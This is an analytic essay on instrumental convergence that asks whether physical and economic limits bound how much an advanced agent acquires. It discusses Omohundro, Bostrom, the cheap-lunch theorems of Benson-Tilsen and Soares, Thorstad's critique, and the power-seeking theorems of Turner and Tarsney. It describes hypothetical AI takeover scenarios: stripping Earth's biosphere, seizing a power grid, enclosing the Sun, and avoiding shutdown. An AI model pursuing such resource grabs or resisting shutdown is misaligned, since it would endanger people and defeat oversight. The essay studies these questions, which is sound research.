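# Do physical and economic limits bound resource acquisition by advanced agents?

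## Why agents are expected to acquire resources, and what a limit could change

An *agent* here is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome. People are agents, and companies and chess programs are too, at least roughly. A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means. For someone saving up to see Kyoto, the trip is a final goal and the savings are an instrumental one. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. A *resource* here is anything that expands what an agent can do and is useful for many goals, such as energy, matter, computing power or money.

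The thesis matters in debates about artificial intelligence because it would let us predict something about a very capable machine without knowing its goal. If nearly any goal gives a reason to acquire more matter and energy, a harmless-sounding goal is little assurance that the machine is safe. But collecting matter and energy uses up resources, physics limits how much any agent can ever reach, other agents want them too, and additional units may be less useful than the first. Some of these limits might remove the reason to acquire more, while others might only determine how much an agent gets or how fast.

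### From any goal to more resources

The argument goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) notes that everything an agent does, from computing to building, uses matter, space, time and free energy (energy still available to drive a process). A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average outcome by its own measure. More of these four resources lets it produce more of what it values, so it has a reason to acquire them. Omohundro describes such agents as "devices for converting resources into expected utility".

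The standard illustration, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a chess robot that values nothing except winning games against good players. It has reason to acquire computing power to run its search and money to buy chess books and tutors. On a longer horizon, it also has reason to explore space, where most resources lie. It has reason to hurry because resources it gets early serve it for longer, and arriving early can shut others out.

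Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts the idea but objects to the word. He notes that nobody has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, yet filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal among people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want. The distinction matters for limits because a hunger can persist after it stops being useful, while an instrumental reason lasts only as long as the means serves the end. When Omohundro says that systems with built-in limits on resource use will still "feel the pressure" to get more, he seems to treat an instrumental reason as if it were a hunger. His own account allows that an agent will not act on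 a drive if its goal explicitly rewards holding back.

Bostrom's version of the thesis is that certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Both uses of "wide range" leave room for exceptions. So does the underlying assumption that generic resources help toward any end, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) acknowledges "involves quite a bit of idealization". Work since Bostrom's has formalized the reasoning, including a model in which an agent strips the resources from any region where doing so yields a net gain, and theorems about when keeping options open is worth what the agent gives up.

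### Bostrom's qualifications

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence (an agent that reasons far better than any human) would want more than the hardware needed to run its own mind, even if it had no society to impress. People accumulate wealth partly for status and influence, but he gives two other reasons to acquire resources. First, mature technology could turn basic resources into almost anything, including faster thinking, longer operation, simulated worlds, backup systems and defenses. Second, resources would become easier to get. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from local materials, a single successful launch is enough to settle a large part of the observable universe.

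Even an agent whose goal concerns only one planet would then seek distant matter, since it could use that matter to compute better plans for the planet or to guard it. Bostrom says that this might continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns, because the cost of each addition also keeps declining. The outcome depends on how fast cost falls relative to value. Suppose that successive units are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, halving each time. If each costs 3, the agent stops after two. If the costs start at 3 and also halve, every unit is worth getting. But if the cost levels off anywhere above zero, it will eventually exceed the halving value. Launching the probe may be a one-off expense, but running a distant computer and sending its answers home may not be.

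A footnote gives an extreme example: an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could still pursue unlimited resources to keep checking the count, "if there were no relevant cost" in doing so and no alternative with a higher expected utility. The example shows that when acquiring resources has no cost, any benefit is enough, even slightly more certainty. It does not show that modest goals don't help, though people often cite it that way.

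Many agents, including people, discount the future, valuing later results less than earlier ones. Bostrom argues that this would not bring a slow expansion to a halt at some date, because the same discount factor applies to the resources spent on a far-future probe and the resources it will gather. Suppose a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 3 after a fixed wait, over which discounting halves their value. At launch, the agent is trading 1 for 1.5. If the launch is a hundred million years away, both values are minute today, but the gain is still 1.5 times what the agent spends. An agent that discounts more steeply, so that the 3 units are worth only 0.75 at launch, would never send a probe. A discount rate can therefore prevent expansion from starting, but it sets no date for expansion to end, provided that the wait between spending and gaining does not lengthen as the frontier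 moves away.

Bostrom's strongest claims concern what he calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals or opposition. He says that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn raw matter into useful infrastructure, may often find further investment not worthwhile. The same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power. A latecomer may find every reachable region taken, and an agent that cannot rule out powerful rivals faces strategic complications that he admits are not yet well understood. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already made a related argument against Omohundro, that an AI that might beat humanity but could not be confident of it has less chance of success, and so less motive to fight when it could cooperate.

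Bostrom describes an agent without rivals whose infrastructure grows as a sphere, at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter out of reach. His account therefore includes a strict physical limit, but the agent never has enough resources before reaching it.

### The marginal condition

What these qualifications have in common fits in one line:

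**Acquire one more unit only if the value it adds to the agent's goal exceeds everything it costs to get, hold and use.**

Economists call this reasoning at the margin, because it considers the next unit rather than the average. Take a household that heats with wood. The first load of the winter keeps the pipes from freezing and is worth, say, $400 to the family. The second is worth $250, the third $120, and the fourth, which would mostly rot in the shed, $60. Each load costs $100, counting the price, hauling, stacking and space, so the family buys three. Four loads would be worth $830 and cost $400, so they would still be a good deal on average, but the family would lose $40 on the fourth.

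Costs can include things that no invoice shows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the cleanest statement of what follows when they are all absent. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent, let Π₂ be a larger set that contains all of Π₁, and let V(π) be the expected value of plan π. If the old plans keep their values and remain available at no extra cost, then

sup V over Π₂ ≥ sup V over Π₁,

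where "sup" means the best value attainable, or approachable, within the set. The proof is that the agent can always ignore the new options. This is about as much as anyone can establish for resources in general, and it is weak: the two sides may be equal, in which case the additions are useless. Real acquisition also takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke other parties to respond, so an agent that acquires something seldom keeps all its old plans at their old values.

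An agent's other values can also weigh against acquiring resources. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that some means would help with many goals, the claim that many agents will pursue those means, and the much stronger claim that they will do so to a catastrophic degree. He says that money would help him with a great deal, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In terms of the marginal condition, he would lose more of what he values by robbing the bank than he would gain from the money. A defender of convergence can answer that a machine indifferent to people would have no such loss. That may be so, but it is a premise about what the machine values, and it needs an argument separate from the usefulness of money.

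Finally, acquiring a unit of a resource takes effort that the agent could have used for something else. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" addresses this tradeoff. For example, a body has limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would do more good than the lung tissue it displaces, the heart should grow until the last bit of space does equal good in either organ. Similarly, an agent that finds energy hard to get may improve its algorithms, and one that has run out of improvements may look for more energy. So a limit on one resource often leads an agent to acquire a different one, or to use what it has more efficiently, rather than to stop acquiring resources.

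### What a limit can do

A limit can set a *ceiling* on how much an agent could ever acquire or compute, whatever it wants. It can also slow acquisition, raise the cost of the next unit, or lower that unit's value. The household's winter shows how these effects differ.

| Change to the household's situation | Loads it buys | Would it take another at $100? |
|---|---|---|
| No change: loads worth $400, $250, $120, $60; cost $100 each | 3 | No |
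| The woodcutter has only ten loads | 3 | No |
| The woodcutter has only two loads | 2 | Yes |
| The woodcutter delivers one load a month | 3, by the third month | No |
| Each load costs $130 | 2 | Yes |
| New insulation halves the value of every load | 2 | No |

Under three of the changes, the household stops at two loads, but for different reasons. With better insulation, two loads are all it wants. At $130, it declines a third load that it would take at the old price. When the woodcutter runs out, the household would still gain $20 from a third load, so it will call other woodcutters. Economists would call this scarcity binding. An agent facing a binding limit still has a reason to acquire more, so it looks for ways around the limit.

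A *stopping point*, unlike a ceiling, is the amount beyond which the agent itself has no reason to acquire more. Suppose every unit is worth 3 to an agent and costs 1. If ten units exist, the agent takes all ten and gains 20. If a thousand exist, it takes them all and gains 2,000. The last unit adds 2, just as the first did, so the agent has no reason to stop before the ceiling. More generally, suppose each unit's value falls, or its cost rises, as the total grows. Let *x*\* be the amount at which value and cost are equal, and let *C* be the ceiling. The agent acquires the smaller of *x*\* and *C*. If value stays above cost up to the ceiling, there is no *x*\* below it and the agent acquires *C*.

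The ceiling can, however, affect whether an agent starts at all. Suppose an agent must invest 50 in a probe before it can gain anything, and each star system the probe reaches then yields a net 0.1. With 100 systems in reach, the total gain is 10, which is too little to recover the investment. With 1,000 in reach, the gain is 100, so the agent launches the probe and goes on to all 1,000. When an agent can't undertake a project in pieces, the "unit" in the marginal condition has to be the whole project. Once the agent has made the initial investment, the ceiling gives it no reason to stop partway.

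Slower acquisition does not change the final total in the table because the winter is long enough. If spring came after two months, a rate of one load a month would set a ceiling of two loads. Delay also makes late resources worth less to an impatient agent. One physical fact can therefore work in several of these ways at once, depending on whether the goal has a deadline and how heavily the agent discounts the future.

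### Three senses of "self-defeating"

Critics sometimes say that unlimited acquisition would defeat itself, which can mean that the agent spends more than it gains. Omohundro describes a traveler who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in a circle, wasting time and fuel. He also recalls a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. An agent that spends 5 on units worth 3 is in much the same position. Such purchases are mistakes because they violate the marginal condition, and Omohundro expects a system that can inspect and rewrite itself to remove the tendencies behind them. High costs may well make much acquisition self-defeating in this sense, but a competent agent would then avoid it.

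An agent may also damage something it needs. A farmer who eats the seed corn has more food this week but no harvest. An AI that seized a power grid and drove off the technicians who maintain it would gain electricity only until the first serious fault. Each step can look worthwhile because the loss comes later or in another part of the system, so the danger is greatest for an agent that tracks such losses poorly. An agent that takes them into account may acquire resources more slowly, use another route, or wait until it can replace what it would destroy. This would protect the technicians only as long as the agent needed them.

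The remaining sense involves more than one agent, and better accounting by each of them does not solve the problem. Suppose that two agents hold 5 units each, and that either can spend 2 on a raid that takes 3 from the other. Each gains 1 by raiding, whatever the other does, but if both raid, both finish with 3. Each raid satisfies the marginal condition, yet together they destroy 4 of the original 10 units. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, observes that global irrationality often comes from a conflict between local rationalities. His company's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), sketches how this might look among advanced machines. Each makes itself so complicated that competitors must waste resources to sense and model it, which he calls "Mutually Assured Distraction". He adds that the waste gives all sides an incentive to set up some form of peaceful coexistence. In the raiding example,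 an enforceable truce would be worth 2 units to each agent. Without one, each still has a reason to raid, despite the losses they impose on each other.

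## A model in which an agent strips any region that yields a net gain

The marginal condition compares the value of the next unit with its cost, but leaves out where that unit comes from. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) address this with a small mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They ask when an agent would leave alone a part of the world it does not care about, such as the part where people live, and conclude that it rarely would. They expect readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious to find the theorems trivial, but the model is still useful because it makes the assumptions about cost explicit.

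### Regions, resources and lunches

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. At each time step, each region *i* is in some state sᵢ, and the agent picks an action aᵢ for every region at once. A fixed rule determines each region's next state from its current state and the action there, so an action in one region doesn't directly change the state of another.

The regions are connected by the agent's pool of resources, which can include energy, machines and know-how. At each step, the agent allocates separate parts of the pool to different regions. Its allocation Rᵢ to region *i* determines which actions it can take there. It then gets back a set Bᵢ, which may be larger than Rᵢ, smaller, or different in kind. Its new pool is everything it got back plus everything it kept in reserve. The model also covers space travel, since the agent has no influence over a distant region until it has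 spent the resources needed for the trip.

After finitely many steps the agent halts, and only the final state counts:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent picks a strategy with the highest U among those its resources allow. It is *indifferent* to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region, in which case it acts there only for the resources.

Suppose a gardener cares only about her garden, which is next to a wood. A *null action* gives the agent nothing beyond what it put in (Bᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ), such as when the gardener strolls among the trees. An action *preserves resources* if the agent gets back at least what it put in (Bᵢ ⊇ Rᵢ). A *cheap lunch* is a series of resource-preserving actions in one region, at least one of which is non-null. If the gardener's axe never wears out, felling a tree is a cheap lunch, because she ends up with the axe and the timber. A *free lunch*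 is a cheap lunch that requires no resources to begin with, such as gathering fallen branches by hand.

### Three theorems

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and some optimal strategy leaves unused the resources needed for a cheap lunch in region *i*. Then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

The proof takes the optimal strategy and replaces its actions in region *i* with the cheap lunch, unless they already include a non-null action. Each step of the cheap lunch returns the resources it uses, so the agent never has less to use elsewhere. The other regions end up as before, and the agent does not care how region *i* ends up, so its utility is unchanged.

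This is a weak result. If the gardener has no use for timber, felling the tree and leaving it standing are both among her best plans, so the theorem shows only that she isn't guaranteed to leave it.

**Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without new resources from region *i*. Suppose some plan *b* for those regions has utility U(b) > u, and a cheap lunch in region *i* can supply what *b* needs without disrupting *b*. If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

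The proof here lets *c* be the constant value the agent gives region *i*. A strategy that gets nothing new from region *i* scores at most u + c, while *b* combined with the lunch scores U(b) + c, which is higher. If the gardener's best garden is worth 10 to her without timber and 15 with a timber greenhouse, every best plan gets something from the wood.

**Theorem 3** covers an agent that cares about region *i*, but only up to a point. Δuᵢ is the difference in value to the agent between the region's best and worst states. If U(b) > u + Δuᵢ and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region *i*.

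At worst, stripping the region changes it from the agent's favorite state to its least favorite, which lowers the agent's utility by Δuᵢ, and the gain elsewhere is larger than that. If the state of the wood affects a gardener's utility by at most 3, she will still take something from it, because 15 is more than 10 + 3. If it affects her utility by up to 6, the theorem no longer applies, and her decision depends on how much damage the felling does.

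All three conclusions concern a single non-null action, so a gardener who takes one plank satisfies them as fully as one who clears the wood. Before presenting the model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the much stronger claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", which they support with an example.

### The Bit Universe

In this example, each region is a row of *m* bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered and permanently useless. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 without spending energy, which turns the bit into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It gives each region *i* a weight wᵢ of zero or more and tries to maximize the weighted number of 1s.

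If the agent gives no weight to region *h*, gives some weight to every other region, and can find at least *m* zeros outside *h*, then every optimal strategy leaves at most one bit in *h* unburned. An agent that left two could have done better. If a 0 remained elsewhere, it could have burned one of the two and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained elsewhere, it must have burned at least one bit outside *h*, because the bits it burned in *h* did not supply enough energy to change *m* zeros. It could have burned one of the two bits in *h* instead and, if the bit this saved was a 0, burned the other to turn it into a 1.

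The requirement of *m* zeros elsewhere limits how many bits the agent has a reason to burn. With 100 bits in *h* and only five zeros elsewhere, it has a reason to burn only five. It would be indifferent to burning the other 95, as Theorem 1 allows, but would gain nothing from them. An agent has a reason to strip the whole region only if it still has unmet wants when the region runs out.

An agent may still alter a region it cares about. If *h* has a positive weight, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 there, because the agent could burn one 0 to turn another into a 1. *h* ends up mostly as 1s if the weight is high and mostly as Xs if it is low. Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that people living in *h* would probably be dissatisfied in both cases, because their preferences are complicated and have little to do with the number of 1s.

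In another of the paper's examples, an alternative energy source protects a bit the agent values. Suppose that one bit is a 1 in a region with weight 1, and another is a 0 in a region with weight 3. With only these two, the agent burns the first to change the second to a 1, raising its score from 1 to 3. Now add a 0 in a region with weight 2. The agent burns that bit instead and scores 4. The original 1 survives because the agent values it slightly and can get all the energy it can use elsewhere without lowering its score.

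### When energy is lost on the way

Energy moves between regions without loss in the Bit Universe. A simple variation, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not consider, is that a fraction *t* of each unit is lost in transport. Each burned bit then delivers 1 − *t* units, so each change requires 1/(1 − *t*) burned bits. The agent burns two bits per change if half the energy is lost, and ten if 90% is lost.

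The table shows an agent that can burn bits only in *h*, which has 100 of them, and wants to change five zeros elsewhere. It can save up fractions of a unit.

| Share of energy lost | Bits burned per change | Bits it has reason to burn | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Friction therefore tends to make this agent more destructive until the gain disappears, and then it stops completely. In the last row, all 100 bits would deliver half a unit, too little for even one change. An agent with a thousand zeros to change would burn all 100 bits whether the loss was 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Friction would only reduce the number of changes it could make with them, from 100 to 50 to 10.

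If extraction uses energy, the agent breaks even at a lower loss. When burning each bit uses 0.05 units of the agent's own energy, the net yield at loss t is 0.95 − t. At a loss of 0.9, the agent burns 20 bits per change instead of ten, and at 0.95 it has no reason to burn any.

Concern for the region has a similar effect. Suppose that a 1 in *h* is worth a fifth as much to the agent as a 1 elsewhere. Without friction, the agent destroys a 1 in *h* to gain a 1 elsewhere. At a loss of 0.8, it must destroy five to gain one, so it breaks even. At higher losses, it leaves the 1s in *h* alone. Protecting a region that the agent values slightly can thus take much less inefficiency than protecting one it does not value at all.

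### Solar panels

Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend cheap lunches to cover actions that "pay for themselves", such as building solar panels, which take a lot of energy to produce but return it later. Their Definition 4, however, requires every step of a cheap lunch to preserve resources. Suppose an agent uses five units of energy to build a panel at step 1 and collects one unit at each step from step 2 onward. It recovers the five units by step 6 and has a net gain from step 7, but at step 1 it gets back less than it put in. The panel is therefore not a cheap lunch, and the theorems as stated do not apply to it.

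One fix is to make each time step long enough for the agent to recover the energy it uses to strip a region. Another is to relax the definition so that the agent only has to recover that energy before another part of its plan needs it. The proof of Theorem 1 would still hold under the relaxed definition, because it requires only that the other regions never run short.

Both repairs count the losses from waiting, which the original definition excludes. An agent that halts at step 4 has lost two units on the panel. An agent that could put its five units to better use at step 3 has to count that lost opportunity too. Like the panel, mines, reactors and space probes require a large outlay before they yield a return. Burning a bit is unusual because it yields a return immediately and requires nothing up front.

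### What else the model leaves out

The agent values only the final state, so a unit of resources gained late is worth as much as one gained early. Every action has one known outcome, so no project can fail. Unallocated resources stay in the pool without decaying or needing a guard. Because the regions are separate, the model also excludes most side effects. For example, driving off the technicians in one region would not cut off the agent's power in another unless the modeler had written that loss into the resource rules.

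The model represents other agents only as part of the rule by which a region changes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that it can handle rivals only if the agent has some general way to predict what will happen in regions that contain them, and that an agent able to find the best strategy would have to be "more or less omniscient". They reply that a weaker planner would strip the same region if it could figure out how. That seems right if figuring it out takes little computation, but if it takes a great deal, the agent has to subtract the resources it spends on computation from what it gains by stripping the region.

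With these factors added, many regions would no longer yield a net gain, because a delayed or uncertain gain is worth less and storage uses resources. But the factors would not always make an agent take less. An impatient agent may burn the wood instead of using the solar panel, and one that expects rivals may take a region early to keep them out.

### The energy in Earth's biosphere

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to leave people alone has to show that stripping the human region would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible because life on Earth is rich in energy. Each square meter of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy.

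These figures come from Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), which examines whether microscopic self-copying machines could consume the living world. Freitas assumes about 10 kilograms of biomass per square meter of land and 10⁷ recoverable joules per kilogram. His figure for sunlight is the most that a cloudless eight-hour day might provide. The biomass therefore holds about as much recoverable energy as ten such days of sunlight, and an agent can burn it only once.

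These are gross amounts, which don't subtract the resources used in collection. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that there would be a net gain because humans already get a surplus from the biosphere. That surplus is good evidence that burning wood or growing crops yields a net gain, but weaker evidence that turning living matter into machinery would. Freitas assumes that the chemical work would take about 100 million joules per kilogram. Carbon, the main ingredient of the machines he considers, makes up only about 23% of biomass. Even if the agent processed only the carbon, it would need about 23 million joules per kilogram of biomass, which contains only about 10 million. Freitas doubts that chemical energy alone could complete the conversion, because the machines would store more energy than the organisms they replaced. An agent that wanted the carbon would have to bring in energy from elsewhere,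 such as the Sun.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer the common objection that asteroids and open space offer far more energy than Earth by arguing that an agent can take both. Soares repeats the point in a later essay, *but why would the ai kill us*, and adds that an agent that enclosed the Sun to collect its light would freeze the biosphere without touching it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Earth blocks about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the energy the agent collects by less than a billionth. He argues that an agent with no interest in Earth has no reason to give up even that much.

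This seems correct if the agent is completely indifferent. But the same small number matters differently under Theorem 3, where the gain from stripping a region has to exceed the agent's concern for it. If the gain is less than a billionth of everything the agent can achieve, a concern of one billionth is enough to outweigh it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. A very slight motive might then be enough to save people, though perhaps in a shelter on a ruined planet. Richer sources elsewhere therefore reduce how much an agent has to care about a region before it spares it, though they do not protect the region from an indifferent agent.

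### When time or attention is scarce

The agent in the model can take from both sources because it acts in every region at every step. Suppose instead that it can work in only one region at a time, and that an asteroid yields 100 units per step while the biosphere yields one. The agent gives up 100 units from the asteroid for each step it spends in the biosphere, so it goes to the asteroid. If the asteroid runs out after 50 steps and the agent halts at step 80, it spends the last 30 steps stripping the biosphere. If the asteroid lasts for all 80 steps, it never touches the biosphere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's test still holds, provided that the net gain from stripping the biosphere is calculated after subtracting what the same effort would have yielded elsewhere.

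Scarce attention protects a region much less early in an expansion, when the agent has few better sources of energy within reach. By Freitas's figures, all the biomass on Earth comes to about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or 5 × 10²² joules. The Sun emits that much in little more than a ten-thousandth of a second, so an agent about to enclose the Sun would lose energy overall by stripping the biosphere if this delayed the project by even a thousandth of a second. But an agent that still depends on power stations on Earth could gain a lot, because the same energy is close at hand and equals roughly eighty years of humanity's current consumption.

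The agent could also acquire more attention. Benson-Tilsen and Soares sketch a version of their model in which an agent normally acts only once every hundred turns, but can act more often after it gains certain resources. With enough machines or copies of itself, it could work the asteroid and the biosphere at once. But it would send each new worker wherever that worker added the most, so workers would keep going to asteroids until crowding or exhaustion reduced the gain from one more to what it could add in the biosphere. If that gain were less than the resources needed to make the worker, the agent would not make it. With many asteroids in reach, the agent might not turn to the biosphere for a very long time.

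An agent's lack of spare attention would protect the biosphere only from deliberate stripping. An agent too busy to harvest the biosphere may also be too busy to keep waste heat away from it. Redwood Research gives limited capacity to pursue small sources of value as one reason an agent's slight concern for humans might not save them.

### Thorstad's objections

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines this model in detail and predates Thorstad's paper distinguishing finding power useful from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. He accepts the theorems but doubts that they support much of an argument for catastrophe. Theorems 1 and 2 concern agents that care nothing about a region, and it is no surprise that such agents treat it badly. As an example, Thorstad says that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning.

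Theorem 3 covers agents that care to some extent, but it establishes only that they will sometimes accept a tradeoff. Thorstad points out that most decision-makers sometimes move resources from one place to another, and often should. A catastrophe would require the agent to judge a transfer worthwhile even though it was large enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem does not show how often the gain elsewhere, U(b) − u, will exceed Δuᵢ when the region is the whole human world.

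Moral philosophers and decision theorists have long studied ways to resist such tradeoffs. An agent might have a bounded utility function, so that no gain elsewhere counts for more than a fixed amount, or it might follow rules that forbid some acts regardless of the consequences. Thorstad finds it odd to suppose that an agent clever enough to overpower humanity would have preferences as crude as those in the Bit Universe. Such an agent might understand these ideas without adopting any of them, but the theorems give no reason to expect that.

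He also notes that the weight on region *h* comes from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could make it large. Resources would then flow into the human region instead of out of it. This addresses the draining of *h* but not the other half of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's worry, because the agent would fill *h* with 1s, which helps the people there only if they want 1s. Thorstad is right that the theorems provide no evidence either way on whether designers can write down what people want.

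One of his proposed fixes is to have the agent estimate γ, the probability that humans would judge an act non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². This discourages catastrophic acts without ruling them out. For example, suppose a harmless act has a utility of 10 and a γ of 1, while a terrible act has a utility of a million and a γ of 0.001. Multiplying by γ still leaves the terrible act with 1,000, so the agent prefers it. Multiplying by γ² reduces it to 1, but a terrible act with a utility of a hundred million would still be left with 100. Thorstad's alternative is to have the agent ignore any act whose γ falls below a threshold. This works however high the act's utility is, as long as the agent estimates γ accurately even for plans unlike any that people have judged.

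## Theorems about power and options when acquisition has a cost

The cheap-lunch model tracks resources in detail, but only for an agent whose goal the modeler has specified. Other theorems leave the goal unspecified and show that having more options helps with a wide range of goals. They build on the result that giving an agent more plans to choose from, at no cost, cannot lower the value of its best plan, and they still need some version of that no-cost assumption.

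### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The agent is always in one of finitely many states, and its action determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function R gives every state a number, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much of its value a reward keeps for each step of waiting. V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. The power of that state is

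POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total into a reward per step, so that power stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a traveler reaches a fork and will settle for good wherever she goes. The left road leads to a village with one inn, and the right road leads to a town with two. The value of each inn to her is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The village's power is the average value of its only inn, which is 1/2, and the town's power is the average value of the better of its two inns, which is 2/3.

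A different assumption about goals could reverse this. If nearly all travelers loved the village inn, the village would have more power. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" by taking any assignment of rewards to states and listing every way to rearrange those rewards. An action tends to be optimal if, on every such list, at least as many arrangements favor it as favor the alternative. If the three inns are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, the best inn is in the town in four of the six orders, and the traveler goes right in those four.

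The general proof pairs up the arrangements of rewards. If relabeling some states turns everything the agent can do on the left into part of what it can do on the right, then swapping the matching rewards turns each arrangement that favors left into one that favors right. So for any set of rewards, at least as many arrangements favor right as favor left. If right also offers an extra option that would be best for some goal, then for some sets of rewards, more arrangements favor right than left.

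This matching covers timing as well as destinations. If the town is a day farther away than the village, the theorem no longer applies to a traveler who discounts future rewards. With uniformly distributed values and no reward on the road, the town is the better choice with probability 2γ/3, so she will more often prefer the village once γ falls below 3/4. Turner and colleagues also prove a more widely applicable theorem based only on where an agent can end up. It applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, which a finite delay does not reduce. They use it to argue that such agents tend to avoid being shut down, since shutdown is a single state with no exit and most environments offer many other places to end up.

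None of these theorems includes a stock of resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They present this as an extrapolation and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. Money usually widens the range of states a person can reach, but someone who spends a year earning it gives up whatever else she could have done that year, so her new options do not include a copy of all her old ones.

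Even within the model, the more powerful position is not always the better choice. In an example from the paper's appendix, an agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or one with a power of 2/3, but moving to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time. That state gives access to three final destinations, but the other move leads more directly to two of them, so the agent should choose the more powerful state only if it wants the third.

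Options also have to be usable to add to an agent's power. In another of their examples, a door on the left leads to two easily reached outcomes and a door on the right leads to three, but two of those three each require one exact action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. With uniformly distributed values, an agent that knew those actions would have a power of 3/4 on the right. An agent that could not find them would have 1/2 on the right and 2/3 on the left, so it would do better on the left despite having fewer outcomes there.

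### Larger sets of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a more general model, in which the agent's utility need not be a sum of rewards over time. The agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each plan gives every outcome a probability. This set of probabilities is called a *lottery*, and the agent's power is the range of lotteries it can choose from. The agent's utilities for the outcomes are random numbers between 0 and 1. Their distribution treats all outcomes alike and rules out no pattern of preferences, except that indifference between all outcomes has zero probability.

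Tarsney proves two main results. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it but not certain to. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the smaller set lies entirely in its interior, a random agent chooses the position with the larger set with probability 1. For example, suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent with a small budget can raise the probability of any one of them to 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With a large budget, it can raise any one to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. The large budget is better whichever outcome the agent likes best. If the extra money helped with only one outcome, agents that disliked that outcome would gain nothing from it.

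Suppose that trying to get the large budget adds a fourth outcome, ruin, with probability *p*. Every lottery on that path then includes some chance of ruin, so that path offers none of the lotteries available with the small budget. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, so the inclusion result no longer applies.

Tarsney shows that any agent with preferences will still run a small enough risk to reach a position that is better in every direction, but how small depends on the agent's goal. A *hard-to-please* agent values its favorite outcome at 1 and everything else, including ruin, at 0. The small budget is worth 0.5 to it and the large one 0.8, so it will accept up to a 37.5% risk of ruin to get the large one. An *easy-to-please* agent also values its favorite at 1 and ruin at 0, but values the other two outcomes at 0.9. The budgets are worth 0.95 and 0.98 to this agent, so it will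 accept a risk of only about 3%, even though it would gain exactly the same power as the first agent.

Tarsney acknowledges that real options rarely stand in these relations, because most choices close off something. He compares his results to the theorem that free information never harms a rational agent, which is instructive even though information is almost never free. He also finds a broader measure of power that ignores which particular outcomes an agent can influence, and random agents are still more likely than not to choose greater power by this measure. But he proves that no measure can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will prefer.

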